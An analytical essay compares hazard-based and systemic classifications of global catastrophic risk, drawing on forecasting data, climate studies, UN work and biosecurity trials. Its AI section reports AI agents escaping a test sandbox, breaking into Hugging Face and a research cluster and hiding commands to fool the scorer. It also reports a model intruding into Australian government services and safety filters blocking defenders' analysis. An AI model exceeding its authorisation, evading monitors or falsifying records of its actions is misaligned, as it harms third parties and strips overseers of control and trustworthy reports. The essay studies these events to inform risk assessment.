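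For people who give the far future overriding weight, the length of the recovery hardly matters. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill says the Earth will stay habitable for humans for perhaps 500 million more years. Even a 33,000-year recovery would take up less than 0.01% of that time. But it would also last more than a thousand generations, in most of which parents would bury many of their children. Anyone who cares about those people, or about the billions who would die at the start, has reason to prevent a collapse whether or not it is permanent.

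In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues tried to compare civilisation's possible futures over very long periods. They thought civilisation was unlikely to stay roughly as it is for millions of years, so avoiding a collapse would probably not preserve the present indefinitely. They concluded that whether to act now to change civilisation's long-term course depends on ethics as well as evidence.

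Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, propose that researchers study catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of whether humanity should continue, and that the public have more say over the value judgements. The separation would help readers see which part of a ranking comes from evidence, but it wouldn't produce a ranking, because a government still has to decide how many present deaths it would accept to reduce a small chance of extinction.

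Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the two sides have a practical reason to cooperate, because a world that avoids lesser catastrophes will have more money, better foresight and more capable institutions when an extinction-level threat arrives. That is plausible, and it gives people who care mainly about extinction some reason to prevent collapses. How much they should spend on preventing collapses depends on how much more a dollar would achieve if spent directly on extinction threats.

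### What research could settle

Few people have studied recovery, partly because it spans history, economics and biology, as 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out. Much of it can still be studied with ordinary research methods. Geologists could map the coal that people could reach with hand tools. Agronomists could estimate harvests without fertiliser or modern seed in a world several degrees warmer, using crop models like those Xia and colleagues used for nuclear winter. Researchers could also give untrained volunteers a manual and a scrapyard and measure how many build a working pump.

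Such work would narrow the estimates of how hard rebuilding would be. It would help much less in estimating how often farming societies industrialise, because industrialisation has begun independently only once and the world is now too connected for a second independent case. The politics of a recovered world are even harder to predict.

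## Does capable AI fit a classification built on vulnerability?

The three factors in Liu and colleagues' formula are not independent even for a lava flow, since a rampart may divert the lava from one building to another. But an AI system that could search for weaknesses, or create new ones, would be less like lava than like a burglar who picks the house with the open window, and the hazard would then depend on the vulnerability.

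### Ten weak points

Suppose an electricity network has ten weak points, and a failure at any of them would black out a country. If engineers repair nine, the chance that a fault at a random one of the ten points causes a blackout falls from 100% to 10%. An attacker who can test all ten will still find the remaining weak point and cause a blackout every time, so the repairs do not protect against that attacker.

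Most attackers cannot test everything unnoticed. Suppose the attacker tries the ten points in random order, and after each failed attempt there is some chance that the defenders notice and stop the attack.

| Chance that defenders stop the attacker after each failed attempt | Attacker's chance of success after nine repairs | Reduction due to the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | None |
| 10% | 65% | 35% |
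| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% |

In the top row the attacker can search for as long as it takes, while in the bottom row it gets a single try and is no more dangerous than a random fault. The Bay Area case for giving resilience little weight depends on conditions close to the top row, and it weakens quickly as detection improves. Repairs and monitoring also make each other more valuable, which is easy to miss when vulnerability is a single number.

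The example still understates the defenders' difficulty, because it fixes the number of weak points at ten. A capable attacker might find an eleventh that the engineers did not know about.

It is also hard to assign an AI system's capabilities to a single factor of risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats them as the hazard, because the same biological knowledge can serve medical research or a weapon. But the danger from a model's ability to break into computers depends on how secure those computers are. The same model could be a much more serious hazard to a careless company than to a careful one, so a researcher can't measure the hazard without also considering the vulnerability.

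### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI system is an independent hazard if it causes harm through its own decisions, without anyone directing it to. It is an amplifier if it gives a malicious person new skills or makes an existing weakness more dangerous. In their conceptual analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw a similar distinction and warn that the categories overlap. They do overlap in the best-documented case so far.

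In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

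Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The agents soon found a way to produce the hidden data without using the flaw, but in their logged reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the data was obtained, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

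This is strong evidence that AI can be an independent hazard. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and some agents went ahead with the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised. MIRI's argument predicts this sort of persistence.

The attack is much weaker evidence for a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they aimed at lasting power over people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. Most worryingly, agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small experiments meant to fool the scorer, but they could also mislead a person reading the transcripts.

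METR describes the investigation's limits at length. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and the agents made frequent errors. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says the company cut nothing important without explanation. The investigation stopped at 13 July, so it left out the following week, when agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

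### How much did the weaknesses matter?

The attack was a serious breach of one company, but the damage was modest and fell far short of a global catastrophe. According to the technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the agents stole no critical data.

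Ordinary failures of prevention explain much of what went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the missed signals as the main lesson of the technical report. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to the test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used, withdrew their credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found a different weakness and built a new message board. OpenAI did not notice the new activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in.

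That sequence resembles the upper rows of the table. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents could keep searching with little chance that anyone would stop them. Better monitoring might have ended the episode in June, even if every weakness had remained.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, goes further in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He finds the story "boring", a failure of security operations that reveals little about AI. OpenAI had put agents trained to find flaws into an enclosure that was not built for hostile code and let all of them reach one shared service. Engineers have known for about thirty years to assume that such enclosures will fail. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly describes the attack's moves as familiar and only the operator's speed and autonomy as new.

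Both are probably right about the remedies, and the incident is an excellent example of the dull institutional weaknesses that Liu and colleagues describe. But the title of Horatau's article overstates the case. A badly built enclosure does not harm third parties when it holds ordinary software, and earlier software did not respond to an impossible task by organising hundreds of copies of itself to attack another company. The incident therefore shows that the AI was a hazard in its own right, although its effects depended on existing weaknesses.

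The test conditions make it hard to generalise. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it says the protections on its public products would have detected the attack. METR did not test this, but thinks those protections would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The models may also have hacked because they were being tested on hacking.

An earlier case weakens that suspicion. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to the websites of several Australian public bodies during training in June. In the most serious case, an experimental model was asked to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login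 details. The task was routine research, and nobody had asked for an attack. OpenAI says that the model did not reach patient records. The company apologised in September, and by early October the number of affected bodies had grown from four to five.

AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI analysis of the attack records took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai on its own machines. The filters reduce misuse but slowed the response to an attack, a small example of the harmful cures that Liu and colleagues warned about.

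### What tests of skill can show

Most of the other evidence measures what AI systems can do, which is not enough to determine whether AI will be a hazard or an amplifier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that the best systems completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. It had also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. A criminal could use those skills, and so could a system that escaped its developers' control, so the findings make both accounts more plausible. The institute has since reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own tests. METR adds that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, which suggests that the July behaviour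 was not unique to one laboratory.

Biology offers a cleaner test of amplification, because a person has to do the laboratory work. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) report in *Dark Speculation* that the model made little appreciable difference. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested practical work rather than planning. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps needed to make a virus. Some could use mid-2025 language models, and the others had only the internet.

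About 5% of the novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. These were four and five people, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

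The result is reassuring about novices using those models, but the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Because the groups were small and few participants succeeded, it could reliably have detected only a rise to about 22%, more than three times the rate in the internet group. It also does not show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are a more likely source of a dangerous pathogen, and the models have improved considerably since. The trial is evidence only about AI as an amplifier. A system that decided on its own to seize power would not need to teach a novice to grow cells, although it might need people to do laboratory work for it.

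The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, covers both misuse of AI and loss of control over it. It found that criminals and state-backed hackers were already using AI, and that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On loss of control, it judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. The report appeared in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack does not overturn the judgement about capabilities, because OpenAI regained control, but it makes AI systems look closer to having them.

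### Connection is not the same as spread

Evidence that AI can break into a company, or help someone else do so, does not show that the damage would spread worldwide. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relies on such spread, as does much of the later Cambridge work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that interconnection alone does not establish that a failure will spread. Someone who predicts a cascade has to identify the dependencies that would carry the damage and explain why spare capacity, other suppliers and emergency procedures would not stop it. They cite well-known models in which linked networks collapse more easily than separate ones, but point out that applying those models to real infrastructure requires evidence about how it is connected and protected.

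They also distinguish two kinds of failure that people tend to lump together as "systemic". If ten hospitals use the same faulty software and all stop on the same morning, the failures share a cause, but none of them caused another. If a power cut stops a water pump and the lack of water closes a hospital, the failure has spread. More varied software would help in the first case, and a backup generator would help in the second. Counting how many services failed at once cannot show which kind of failure happened.

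The July attack involved both. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so they tended to respond to impossible tasks in the same way. They then shared their discoveries on the message board, and login details that one agent found were soon available to hundreds of others. Isolating the agents properly would have stopped the spread. Using more varied models might have reduced the shared tendency, though copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack.

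Outside the test, however, the damage did not spread far. Hugging Face serves more than 18 million developers and researchers, according to a figure quoted in Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), so it is the kind of hub that worries researchers of systemic risk. No published account describes a chain of failures among its users. That supports Sienicki and Sienicki's caution only weakly, because the agents were looking for information about a test, and an attacker who wanted to reach those users would have used the same access differently.

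Arnscheidt and colleagues warned that separate risk estimates will not sum to the total if dangers interact. Sienicki and Sienicki specify that expected losses do add up, even for linked failures, provided that analysts account for the links in each estimate and count nothing twice. As with the Oxford layers of defence, links can still greatly increase the chance of a catastrophe that needs several systems to fail together, while the average loss stays the same.

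Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any disaster, falls outside this scheme. Sienicki and Sienicki count it separately from outcomes that begin with a catastrophe. It also fits awkwardly into the Cambridge grid, where every scenario starts with a critical system breaking down. People might lose the ability to decide what farms, hospitals and power stations are for even while all of them worked better than before.

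Their analysis estimates no probabilities, and its equations are illustrations that nobody has fitted to data. It is most useful as a list of what each side still has to prove. MIRI has to show how a system that cheats on tests would become one that could defeat humanity, and supporters of the cascade view have to show how a local AI failure would spread across the world.

### What would favour each account

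An incident should change someone's confidence in the two accounts only to the extent that it was more likely under one than the other. Suppose someone gave the takeover account a 10% chance of being right, and thought an attack like the one in July was twice as likely if that account was right as if it was wrong. The attack should raise that 10% to about 18%. Someone who shares Horatau's view that such a careless test was bound to go wrong might think the attack only 1.1 times as likely, and should move to about 11%. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told a conference in November 2026 that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero. As Exame observes, that is his personal judgement, and the incident does not provide a rate for future catastrophes.

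Finding out why the agents behaved as they did would provide more informative evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer several questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. OpenAI has already found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. If changes to training remove the behaviour and it stays away in more capable models, misalignment will look like a hazard that engineers can manage. If it keeps returning in forms that are harder to detect, and especially if agents begin to deceive human investigators as well as scoring programs, the takeover account will become much more plausible.

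The table of weak points suggests an experiment in which researchers build a copy of a company's network, repair its known flaws one at a time, and measure how much longer AI agents take to break in after each repair. If the time rises steeply, vulnerability works much as the Cambridge researchers suppose, even against an adaptive attacker. If it hardly changes, counting repaired weaknesses is of little use.

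The amplifier account would be stronger if larger trials with newer models showed a clear benefit to novices or, more importantly, to people with some training. It would also be stronger if similar AI-assisted attacks did far more damage to badly run organisations than to well-run ones, or if a fault in one widely used AI system caused failures in organisations that did not use it.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring the chances that people detect dangerous behaviour in time, that they stop it once they have detected it, and that essential services recover. The July case is discouraging, because 55 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised access to the internet, on 26 May, and the day OpenAI began to contain them. Measurements from small incidents may not apply to a much more capable system, but they would at least replace some guesses.

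Past incidents alone cannot show every kind of disaster that AI might cause. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of expecting only what has happened before the "Lucretius problem". They propose that one group write detailed scenarios while insurers separately estimate their probability and cost. American terrorism insurance already works partly this way. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect that detailed scenarios would also restrain excessive pessimism, since some would look less likely once someone had written down every step.

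The insurers would, though, face the same difficulty with an adaptive hazard that Cox found in the formula for terrorism. The probability of an attack on any one target depends on how well that target and all the others are protected, so an estimate can go out of date as soon as people act on it.

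## Which classification leads to better decisions?

An official who wants to reduce catastrophic risk has to choose a measure, find someone to carry it out and check whether it worked. A classification is useful if it makes those steps easier, even when the probabilities are uncertain and keep changing.

### Measures that work against several hazards

The main practical promise of the Cambridge approach is that it can identify measures that help against several dangers. Food that grows without much sunlight is the standard example, and robust digital systems are another. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists many ways in which communication networks can fail, including faulty parts, malware, human error, power cuts and solar storms. A water company that can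 run its pumps by hand and restore its software from an offline copy has some protection against most of these failures, without having to predict which one will happen.

A government that budgets hazard by hazard could overlook such a measure. In an invented example, this century's chance of a global catastrophe is 2% from nuclear war, 3% from a pandemic and 0.5% from a large eruption, and three programmes cost the same.

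| Programme | Cut in nuclear risk | Cut in pandemic risk | Cut in eruption risk | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 10% | None | None | 0.20 percentage points |
| Vaccine factories | None | 10% | None | 0.30 percentage points |
| Resilient food supply | 8% | 1% | 30% | 0.34 percentage points |

The food programme removes the most risk, but only an office responsible for volcanoes would choose it. An office responsible for nuclear war would choose arms control, and a pandemic office would choose vaccine factories. The volcano office would probably have the smallest budget because its hazard is the least likely.

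But if the risk from eruptions were 0.1%, the food programme would remove only 0.22 points, less than the vaccine factories would. So a planner who thinks about systems still needs an estimate for each hazard.

### Two climate assessments

Researchers at CSER have applied the approach most fully to climate change. In 2021 S. J. Beard and six co-authors, including Avin and Kemp, published a framework in *Futures* for assessing how warming could contribute to a global catastrophe. The framework combines all three parts of the 2018 classification with research on planetary boundaries and on the governance of catastrophic risks.

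Beard and colleagues' main new idea was what Sundaram and Mani call "global system death spirals", in which repairing or adapting to the damage takes more energy and resources than a society can spare. For example, a country with failing harvests might spend its money on imported grain instead of irrigation, making the next harvests worse. The 2018 grid has no category for such a feedback loop, so they had to go beyond it. They set out only to build a framework and gave no probabilities or spending priorities.

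The 2022 article *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and ten colleagues, had much more influence on public debate. Sundaram and Mani trace its attention to vulnerability back to Liu and colleagues, but the article does not fill in the Cambridge grid. Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst climate outcomes and proposed studying how warming might combine with famine, conflict and financial crises. For example, about 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, and about 2 billion could by 2070 under fairly high emissions and population growth. The affected areas would include parts of two nuclear-armed states and several laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. A study of heat alone would probably have missed that overlap, although the overlap does not show how likely a war or a laboratory accident would be.

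Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that extreme climate scenarios already receive too much attention, because many studies assume a rise in emissions that no longer looks plausible. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic climate risks were still neglected, plausible and safe to study. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Burgess and colleagues had good reason to doubt the highest emissions path, but a vulnerable society might suffer a catastrophe with less warming.

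Kemp and colleagues wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. The panel chose cities for the only special report in its current cycle. So far the two assessments have mainly raised new questions for researchers, and it is hard to point to a government decision that either changed.

### What the United Nations took up

Two of the UNDRR note's seven authors work at CSER, and Avin commented on it, so it was a good opportunity for the 2018 framework to reach policymakers. Stauffer and colleagues nevertheless start with hazards. They explain that research on global catastrophes mostly focuses on hazards, so starting there would help connect it with wider research on systemic risk. They cite the 2018 paper on critical systems once, to support the general point that systemic risks can become global catastrophes. They take their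 definitions of hazard, vulnerability and exposure from UNDRR's terminology.

The expert survey, with 254 responses, cut the list of 302 hazards to ten. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which the list did not include. Some of the ten are not hazards in the usual sense. Antimicrobial resistance makes people more vulnerable to infections, and infrastructure disruption is the failure of a critical system. Environmental damage from conflict is a consequence of armed conflict, which has its own entry. The ten therefore mix causes, weaknesses and effects, so adding up a risk estimate for each would count some disasters twice.

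The systemic approach is more visible in the next step, where Stauffer and colleagues identify ten characteristics that escalating hazards share. These include the ability to spread by themselves, to overwhelm normal emergency services and to erode trust between governments. They hope that preparing for these characteristics will make governments readier for hazards nobody has foreseen. They also recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing. This is sensible advice, but some of the characteristics are too broad to guide a decision. "Uncertainty and complexity", for example, also describes pensions policy.

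Sundaram and Mani originally prepared their review, published in 2025, to inform the UNDRR note. They give both 2018 papers much more space, and credit the critical-systems framework with showing where extra resilience could help against several hazards. But they still discuss governance hazard by hazard, as the institutions do, and say that the indirect, cascading effects in the systemic account present "unique challenges" for managing the risks. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* later included an online session on what the note meant for governments. UN officials have therefore adopted some of the ideas and vocabulary of the systemic approach, but there is little sign that they use the classification itself.

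### Would two users agree?

If two officials put the same scenario in different categories, they may consult different experts and choose different measures. No published study seems to have tested whether people working separately would classify a scenario the same way under the 2018 scheme. Avin and colleagues chose and classified the original scenarios together, so their work doesn't show whether independent users would agree.

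The UNDRR survey provides the nearest evidence, though it concerned a different judgement. All 26 experts who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. On flash floods, 38 thought they could escalate and 39 did not. These experts may have disagreed about how floods affect the world rather than about what a category means. Even so, the split suggests that asking experts whether a hazard "could" escalate will produce unreliable answers for all but the most obvious cases.

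A proper test would be inexpensive. Researchers could give 40 written scenarios to several users and compare their answers, allowing for agreement by chance. Suppose two users agree on 32 of the 40 (80%) about whether something that copies itself would spread the harm. If each answered yes 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of scenarios by chance alone, so their actual agreement would be only three-eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

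Hazard lists are probably easier to use consistently because most of their entries are familiar, but they need the same test. If an AI system gives a false warning and a government responds with nuclear weapons, one user may classify the disaster under AI and another under nuclear war. A virus that escapes from a laboratory could go under pandemics or biotechnology.

### What a list of hazards makes possible

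Planning for asteroid impacts shows how well a hazard-based system can work. The hazard has an agreed measure, an agreed threshold and a body that must act when the estimate crosses it. In late 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and soon estimated that it had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. According to Sundaram and Mani, this passed the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, has to respond. The network shared information with governments and arranged more observations, which ruled out the danger to the Earth by April 2025. A separate group of space agencies considers how to deflect an asteroid, and American officials regularly practise their response.

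The United States has tried to organise its planning for other catastrophes in a similar way. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment of such dangers. The Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and its emergency agency, FEMA, asked RAND to help. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the six hazards that the act covers. For each, it considers the likelihood and consequences, the quality of the evidence, and whether the risk would change over the next decade. Sundaram and Mani point out that Congress's criteria for choosing its examples are unclear.

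| Hazard | What the RAND team could say about its likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | An object about 3 kilometres wide strikes roughly once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | One of the largest eruptions occurs roughly once in 15,000 years |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C has less than a 1% chance |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% |
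| Pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more frequent; there is little evidence on laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on how people build and use it |

The list produced useful numbers for natural hazards, but far fewer for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI, which many researchers consider the greatest dangers. Organising work by hazard doesn't make up for the lack of evidence on these risks. The RAND team expected the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay level or fall in the next decade and the other four risks to rise, although they could not say by how much the risk from AI would change.

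Classifying risks by hazard shows who could act. Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent each hazard, interrupt the process that leads to harm, reduce its severity and recover afterwards. They find no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so effort should go into warning people and keeping them alive. For nuclear war, they list diplomacy, smaller arsenals, shelters and stockpiles.

The hazard-by-hazard layout also has drawbacks. The team separately recommends stockpiles of food and medicine after a nuclear war, replacement resources to sustain people after a supereruption, and a generally more resilient civilisation after an asteroid impact, although one food programme might serve all three. It marks recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because it considers the ways AI might cause one too uncertain. A planner who focused on critical systems could still make progress, since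 engineers can store spare transformers without knowing what will destroy the old ones.

The act and the RAND team both partly answer this objection. The act also requires a plan for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophic incident, which has to cover systems such as food and water. Willis and colleagues list four factors that change the risk: interactions among the hazards, the pace of technological change, the state of global governance and failures of human development. They recommend plans where the evidence is adequate, more research where it is not, and adaptable strategies where uncertainty will remain. Officials who followed only the first recommendation might prepare thoroughly for asteroids but hardly at all for AI.

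### The forecasting tournament

A forecaster can attach a number to a hazard if its definition is clear enough for someone to check later whether it happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. These were the median estimates of the chance of each by 2100:

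| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The participants exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups still disagreed widely, especially about AI. Their numbers still make it easier to see what they disagree about. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. An official who accepted these figures would have to decide which outcome mattered more before ranking the two risks.

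In the superforecasters' median estimates, the three named causes add up to less than half of the total chance of extinction. Medians from separate questions need not add up to the median total, so the difference does not measure the risk from cascades or unforeseen dangers. But forecasting does not have to follow a list of hazards, because organisers can ask for a total without naming any, and they could ask the same people how much of it they attribute to several systems failing together.

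By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

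Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical member of either group did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Combined forecasts were considerably more accurate, and there was weak evidence that they beat the assumption of no change. This supports asking a group instead of relying on one person's estimates, including Ord's.

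The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. So although superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, this does not show that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are nearer the truth. Years without a catastrophe will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a global catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the second forecaster were right than if the first were.

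More of the tournament's questions, including some about AI, climate change and public health emergencies, will have answers in 2030. These may reveal more than the first set because the forecasters had to look further ahead, but they will test the forecasts of extinction only indirectly.

### Can a systemic scheme set priorities?

Critics of the systemic approach argue that if everything contributes to catastrophe, the approach cannot be used to decide what to do first. Halstead makes a version of this objection by listing mispriced water, housing regulation and other ordinary problems. Nearly every campaign can plausibly claim that its problem weakens society and so makes a catastrophe more likely. If a government accepts all these claims, the label "catastrophic risk" no longer helps it decide where to spend money.

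Some published lists of dangers are too long to guide decisions. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2024 study in which Tähtinen and colleagues searched 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises, ranging from uncontrolled AI to a lack of broadband access. Sepasspour reviewed 31 books and seven reports on global catastrophic risk and found eight dangers that appeared most often. A minister can assign an official to each of those eight, but nobody can give proper attention to 153 crises, many of which would never threaten a tenth of humanity.

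Short lists do not guarantee sensible priorities, though. Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69% of explicit mentions of existential threats, while supervolcanoes and AI received little or no attention. The imbalance may reflect the UN's history more than the size of the dangers.

Cremer and Kemp offer a deeper reply in *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021. They argue that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on arbitrary categories, pays too little attention to vulnerability and to methods from other fields of risk assessment, and builds a particular moral outlook into its definitions. A ranking of hazards can then look neutral when it partly reflects its authors' values.

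The ranking of risks in the tournament depends on how they are categorised. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12% and from nuclear war at 8%, so AI ranks first. If the organisers had split AI into deliberate misuse, accidents and takeover, and the experts had given each 4%, nuclear war would have ranked first, even though the total for AI was the same. Counting extinctions instead of catastrophes can also reverse the order, as it does for the superforecasters.

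Cremer and Kemp are right that a list of hazards is not neutral, but this does not answer the critics. Classifying by systems also requires choosing which systems to include, how finely to divide them and which scenarios to consider, as Avin and colleagues did for their table. A statement that inequality "contributes" to catastrophe is much harder to refute than a published percentage, which is at least definite.

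Willis and colleagues take a more practical approach to the disagreement over values. They describe the arguments for and against prioritizing very unlikely disasters that would affect everyone, then look for measures that people with different moral views could accept. Healthier and better-prepared communities, for example, would cope better with both today's disasters and a possible catastrophe. The approach works well for cheap measures with immediate benefits. It helps less when a government must choose between a larger grain reserve and research on controlling advanced AI, because people who disagree about the value of future generations may disagree about that choice too.

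Supporters of the systemic approach can partly answer the objection by choosing vulnerabilities that somebody can measure and manage. Food again provides the clearest examples. After the price rises of 2007–08 and 2010–11, the G20 countries set up the Agricultural Market Information System, which tracks supplies of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and brings officials together when markets become unsettled. In 2022 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. The information system cannot stop a frightened government from restricting exports, and the trade agreement covers a small part of the market. But governments have assigned responsibility for weaknesses in a system as well as for hazards, and forecasters could predict how many countries will restrict wheat exports in the next five years.

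Researchers can also estimate the benefit of a measure better for food than for any other system. A planner can use Xia and colleagues' results to compare the number of people without food after a nuclear war under different assumptions about diets, waste and sharing. Nobody has a comparable model of how many lives a given improvement in public trust would save in a pandemic or a war, so an official comparing that improvement with a vaccine factory would have to guess. Until such estimates exist, officials can use the systemic approach to set priorities for grain, power grids and other systems that researchers know how to model, but it gives them much less help in deciding how much of a budget for preventing catastrophe to spend on inequality, distrust or social unrest.
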